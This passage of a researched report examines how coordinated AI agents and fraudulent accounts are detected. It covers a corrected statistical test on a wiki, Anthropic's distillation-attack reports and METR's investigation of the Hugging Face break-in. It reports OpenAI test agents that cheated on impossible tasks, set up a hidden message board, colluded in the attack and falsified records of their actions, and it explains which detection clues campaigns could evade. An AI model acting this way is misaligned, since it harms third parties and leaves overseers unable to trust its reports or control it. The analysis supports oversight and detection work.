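For example, suppose agents A and B make three edits each, spread over three pages with two edits per page. Both agents edit the first page, A makes both edits to the second, and B makes both edits to the third, so one of the three pairs of edits is mixed. There are 20 ways to assign three As and three Bs to the six edits. Twelve produce one mixed pair and eight produce three, so a single mixed pair is no evidence of coordination.

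The mistake in Murtuza's first program was in step 1, which kept only pairs in which the real agents differed, because the code came from a network diagram that needed only those pairs. In the example, this leaves just the pair from the first page, so 100 percent of the pairs kept are mixed. After a shuffle, both edits in that pair belong to the same agent 40 percent of the time. No shuffle can produce more mixed pairs than the real data, and as the number of pairs grows, hardly any can produce as many. With ten independent pairs of this kind, a shuffle would match the real count only about 0.6 percent of the time.

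In the wiki data, the program counted 2,286,667 pairs, and all of them were mixed. The p-value was about 0.0005, or 1/2,001, the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can produce. The program would have produced the same result for almost any large log, whether or not the agents coordinated. Murtuza noticed the error only because the number of mixed pairs exactly matched the total.

This mistake would have been easy to publish because the Nightingale report had already shown that the agents communicated, so a highly significant p-value would have looked like confirmation.

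### What the corrected test found

The corrected program lists the pairs before it reads the agents' names. Murtuza also limited the main test to agents with at least five edits and left out eight general pages, such as the front page, that many agents edited regardless of what others did.

| Version of the analysis | Pairs | From different agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs filtered by agent (faulty) | 2,286,667 | 100% |
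| Corrected, without the eight general pages | 27,162 | 88.55% |
| Corrected, with the eight general pages | 556,513 | 95.17% |

The share of mixed pairs, 88.55 percent (24,052 pairs), is lower than chance would produce, so it is not strong evidence of coordination. If the 606 agents in the main test had all edited equally often and at random, more than 99 percent of pairs would have been mixed. The same agent therefore edited a page repeatedly more often than expected. Murtuza attributes this to single agents building up long pages of links in one session.

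The corrected p-value is about 0.001, again the smallest possible, this time for a two-sided test. A reader who saw only the p-value might take it as evidence of coordination, although the deviation is in the opposite direction. Murtuza therefore recommends reporting the direction of a result as well as its significance.

The corrected result does not show that the agents worked separately. The shuffles treat every edit as one that any agent could have made, so ordinary editing sessions are enough to make the data look unusual. A null model that kept each session together might give a different result. The test also misses agents that read a message without editing the page, as many agents using a message board would. Murtuza adds that with so many agents, the test has little power to detect moderate coordination.

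Including the eight general pages multiplied the number of pairs by twenty and raised the mixed share to 95 percent. The wiki's front page alone had 2,327 revisions from 342 agents. Such popular pages affect the test in much the same way as a viral post affects a detector on social media. But leaving them out removes evidence, because agents and the moderator repeatedly undid each other's work on the front page.

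The messages are better evidence of coordination. Murtuza found that 4,320 of the 13,692 revisions in this part of the analysis (31.6 percent) contained words agents used to pass on information, such as "relay", "cohort" and "timer". One read "R3 confirmed, urgent status request for next cohort", where R3 stands for a round of questions. An earlier search for general words such as "message" and "reply" had found only 33 revisions. Murtuza checked a sample of 132 of the 4,320 revisions, and each contained at least one of the more reliable terms. This confirms that agents wrote such messages, but it doesn't show how often other agents read or used them.

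Murtuza also found 62 cases, involving 53 different identities, in which an agent recreated a page after the moderator had deleted it. This is weaker evidence of coordination, because agents with the same task might each decide to restore the same missing page without consulting the others.

### Groups that nobody has found

Neither Moltbook nor DseWiki provides a demonstrated case of mimicry. The busiest accounts on Moltbook flooded the forum, and the agents on the wiki did not try to look like an innocent group. One agent tried to impersonate the wiki's moderator with a look-alike username, but that is a different deception from making a group's activity look normal.

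Field studies are better suited to measuring how much ordinary agents resemble each other. Researchers can measure reply times and count duplicate messages and shared instructions without knowing of any attacks. To estimate c from this data, they would also have to group the accounts and establish which groups were benign, which nobody has done for Moltbook. Even then, the result might not apply to agents that do office work for businesses.

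It is much harder to measure how often good mimicry goes undetected. The Nightingale researchers found DseWiki by searching the internet for signs that agents were using public sites to communicate. Five days after their report, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) described further discoveries. Volunteers were still finding new sites the next day, according to *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (Axios, 2026). The number of known sites evidently depended on how hard people had looked.

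Researchers could try to estimate how many sites they have missed, using the method ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have missed. Suppose two teams search independently. The first finds 12 sites and the second finds 10, including 6 of the first team's. The second team has found half of the first team's sites, so its 10 are probably about half of all sites, for a total of about 20. But this assumes that every site is equally easy to find. Both teams would quickly notice agents with "OpenAI" in their names but would probably overlook a group whose pages looked like a hobby club's notes. The estimate would still be about 20 even if there were hundreds of such groups.

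## Operators' reports of coordinated accounts and agents

Companies that run AI services can see payments, network addresses and private prompts, which are hidden from outside researchers who count copied messages on a public forum. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each described a large coordinated group it had found on its own systems.

### Copying a model through 24,000 accounts

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of copying the capabilities of its language model, Claude, through distillation, which means training a weaker model on a stronger model's answers. Companies often distill their own models, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors to distill Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges (a prompt and its answer) through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

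| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | What tied the accounts to the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer vision | Request metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding, tool use | Request metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

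Most of these accounts could have looked ordinary on their own. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each. Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* quotes Anthropic's head of threat intelligence as saying the campaigns lasted from weeks to months. Over 60 days, 670 exchanges would be about 11 a day. A programmer using an AI assistant can easily send more, so a volume limit strict enough to stop these accounts would also stop many ordinary customers.

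The average number of exchanges per account differed widely between laboratories, however. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If that means fewer than 1,000, its accounts averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, while the other two laboratories' accounts averaged about 560. Some of Moonshot's accounts may therefore have been busy enough to attract attention individually.

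Individual prompts also looked ordinary. In Anthropic's example, a prompt tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full. Any company might send that prompt, but it became suspicious when variations arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill. If 500 accounts sent 50,000 such prompts, each would have sent an average of only 100.

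### Resellers as cover

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the laboratories went through resellers, which open many accounts and resell access to them. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one took its place. The network also mixed the copying requests with unrelated ones from other customers, which Anthropic says made detection harder.

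Suppose a tenth of a reseller's requests are used to copy a model, and the reseller spreads all requests evenly over its 20,000 accounts. Each account then sends nine ordinary requests for every copying one, and none looks like a copier. A detector that compares accounts may notice that they all have the same mixture, but this identifies only the reseller, not the customer who is copying the model. Some of the other customers may be programmers who cannot buy access directly. They break Anthropic's regional rules but are not training a competing model.

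A provider can get around this by grouping similar requests, whichever accounts they came from, as the monitor that Brown and colleagues built does.

This would work less well if the copied requests came from real people. Khilar thought relayed customer requests would be the hardest case to detect, and there is some evidence that laboratories have used them. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) lists silently rerouting customers' requests to Claude among the methods in a later Anthropic report. This evidence is weak because the article is only a short summary of another news article. If it is right, the prompts may have been indistinguishable from innocent ones, and Anthropic would have needed other evidence, such as where the requests came from.

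Little else in the February report is mimicry in the strict sense. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its accounts less alike rather than making their similarity look innocent. Anthropic also found that fraudsters often set up accounts through its programmes for education, security research and start-ups. Education accounts could hide coordination well, because thirty students may send nearly the same prompt in the same hour for a homework assignment, but Anthropic does not say that any campaign imitated a class.

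### What gave the campaigns away

Some of the clues Anthropic mentions show only that accounts were alike, while others indicate who controlled the accounts or what they were for. The innocent explanations in the table are possibilities, not findings from the report.

| Clue | What it indicates | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Synchronized timing, identical traffic patterns | Likeness | Agents share a schedule or a tool |
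| Many narrow, repetitive prompts | Likeness, some evidence of purpose | A popular app adds the same instructions to every request |
| Nearly half of the traffic moved to a new Claude model within 24 hours | Likeness, some evidence of purpose | Customers try a new model when it comes out |
| Shared payment methods | Identity | One firm pays for its employees' accounts |
| Related network addresses and infrastructure | Identity | Customers share an office network or a cloud service |
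| Metadata that matched a laboratory's employees | Identity | Employees use Claude for other work |
| Other companies saw the same actors | Identity | The companies relied on the same mistaken clue |
| Requests to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer | Purpose | A teacher wants a worked solution |
| Activity that fitted a laboratory's product plans | Identity and purpose | Coincidence |

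The case against the laboratories is strongest when there is evidence of both who sent the requests and why, because the two together are hard to explain innocently. Metadata can identify a DeepSeek researcher as the sender of a request, but the researcher might have wanted help with ordinary work. Thousands of requests for written-out reasoning suggest that somebody, not necessarily a laboratory, was collecting training data.

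MiniMax's quick move to the new model is weaker evidence than it first appears, because a model release affects every customer at once and many legitimate developers switch on the first day. Anthropic does not say how much of other customers' traffic moved in the same 24 hours, which readers would need to know to judge the evidence.

Some clues are also easier for a campaign to remove than others. It could easily change its timing, and a more careful laboratory would keep its employees' details out of the metadata. Repetition is harder to avoid, because copying even a few skills takes many answers about them. Shared payments would no longer be a clue if a reseller paid for everybody.

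Anthropic explains how it attributed each campaign but not which clue first drew its attention, so its report does not establish that similarity alone would have been enough to find any of them.

### Responses and later reports

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not replied to questions from Fox News when it published its article. OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek in 2025, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). Google reported earlier in February 2026 that it had disrupted attempts to extract the reasoning abilities of its Gemini model. Those attempts used more than 100,000 prompts, according to The Hacker News, which is less than 1 percent of the number in Anthropic's report.

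In September Anthropic described much larger campaigns. *Anthropic детально описує кампанії кібершпигунства від Alibaba, Moonshot AI та DeepSeek* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news article, reports nearly 200 million exchanges in five campaigns. Anthropic attributed 151 million of them, from May to July 2026, to Alibaba. Some prompts disguised a request for Claude's hidden reasoning as a translation job. Such a request is a much better clue than synchronized timing, because ordinary customers hardly ever ask a model to translate its own hidden reasoning.

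EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that on 8 September American agencies accused six Chinese companies of the same practice. This adds some support for Anthropic's claims, but how much depends on whether the agencies had their own evidence or relied on what the AI companies gave them.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. As far as anyone knows, the agents did not try to pass as an innocent group. The incident is still a useful comparison because investigators had records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, which a provider rarely has for a suspicious group of customers.

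The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which each agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them and intended each to work alone. Some tasks were impossible, and agents given one often looked for ways to cheat. They discovered each other on a shared software package server and began leaving messages in its folder names. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used this message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

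Ordinary coordination signals would have been a poor way to pick out the attackers, because attackers and non-attackers took the same test, used the same package server and started in the same large batches. Early on 12 July, many agents on the message board stopped at the same moment. METR thinks something outside the agents probably shut them down, though the stop could look like a planned retreat.

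OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, so communication between agents was not suspicious in itself either. These agents differed because they had improvised their own channel.

The investigators identified the participants and linked them to the attack with three kinds of evidence.

1. To find agents that had used the message board, OpenAI searched their transcripts for its address and the two letters that began nearly every message. This produced 1,196 transcripts.
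2. To find the attackers, METR had a language model read these transcripts and about a hundred others from an earlier search. It marked agents that attacked Hugging Face or clearly prepared to, for example by looking for leaked passwords.
3. To connect the agents to the break-in, OpenAI compared its findings with Hugging Face's. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the stolen credentials that OpenAI found in the agents' files. Its own investigation had also turned up the name of OpenAI's package server and an outside account where the agents stored files.

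Use of the message board was a strong indicator that an agent had joined the attack. Attackers made up about 58 percent of the agents on the board, but at most 3.5 percent of all agents that took the test, assuming at least 20,000 agents took it. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 percent joined the attack.

The choice of search strongly affected how many of the agents involved were found. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by looking for signs of intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's internal systems. It then tried to trace about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack to their authors. Only about 30 percent came from agents in that set, allowing for some authors that the search missed. After the search for board users, METR traced 100 random messages and found the likely author of 99. Incident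 reports rarely include such an estimate of how much the investigators missed. The investigators could make one here because they had a nearly complete copy of the board to sample from.

The figure of 700 attackers is less certain. METR relied heavily on AI agents for its analysis, caught several of their errors late and expects that others remain. The agents it was studying had also learned to falsify records of their own actions. METR's classifier found this in 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, but missed some cases that METR found in other ways. The falsified records that METR saw were small, obvious tests meant for the program that scored the agents. More skilful falsification could have misled METR, because its method depends on reading transcripts.

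On 27 June, before the attack, a security alert led OpenAI staff to agents that were using the package server as a message board, but the staff on call advised that the test did not have to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the messages at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) lists this among several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. The moderator of the German wiki had also noticed agents' activity well before anyone understood what it could lead to.

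### What the operators' figures leave out

Anthropic's February report does not include how many innocent accounts its detectors flagged, how many innocent groups showed the same signals, or how many accounts it had in total. Without these figures, outsiders cannot calculate the detectors' precision or statistical power.

Suppose all 24,000 accounts that Anthropic reported were fraudulent. Its precision would be 96 percent if it had flagged 25,000 accounts in total, but 10 percent if it had flagged 240,000. Its power would be 80 percent if there were 30,000 fraudulent accounts in total, but 10 percent if there were 240,000. The published figure would be 24,000 in every case. A company has good reason to keep its detection methods secret, but an adversary would learn very little from the number of accounts it restored after an appeal.

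Both companies also have an interest in how readers interpret these events. Anthropic uses its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it already supported. It did not publish the metadata behind its accusations, so readers have to trust its attributions. Based on its own preliminary experiments, OpenAI argues that the safeguards it uses for customers would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the transcripts it tested.

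METR's investigation is a partial check on OpenAI's account. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. METR states that, except where noted, nothing removed was important to its conclusions.

A larger problem is that companies can only report the campaigns they detect. Suppose ten laboratories each run a campaign to copy a provider's model, and the provider catches only the three whose accounts share payment cards. Its report would show shared cards in every detected campaign, although the other seven did not have them. If the provider then relied on shared cards to detect campaigns, it would keep missing those seven.

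For the same reason, the rise from 16 million exchanges in February to nearly 200 million in September does not measure how fast copying grew. Laboratories may have copied more, Anthropic may have become better at detecting it, or both. Very large campaigns are also easier to detect, and the one attributed to Alibaba makes up about three-quarters of the later total. A laboratory that needed only 50,000 answers and collected them slowly might appear in neither report.

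Comparing several companies' lists of campaigns would not reliably show how many campaigns went undetected. The method described above for wiki sites, which compares two teams' finds, requires the teams to search independently. Anthropic shares technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, so these companies will tend to find the same campaigns. That overlap would make the number of undetected campaigns look smaller than it is.
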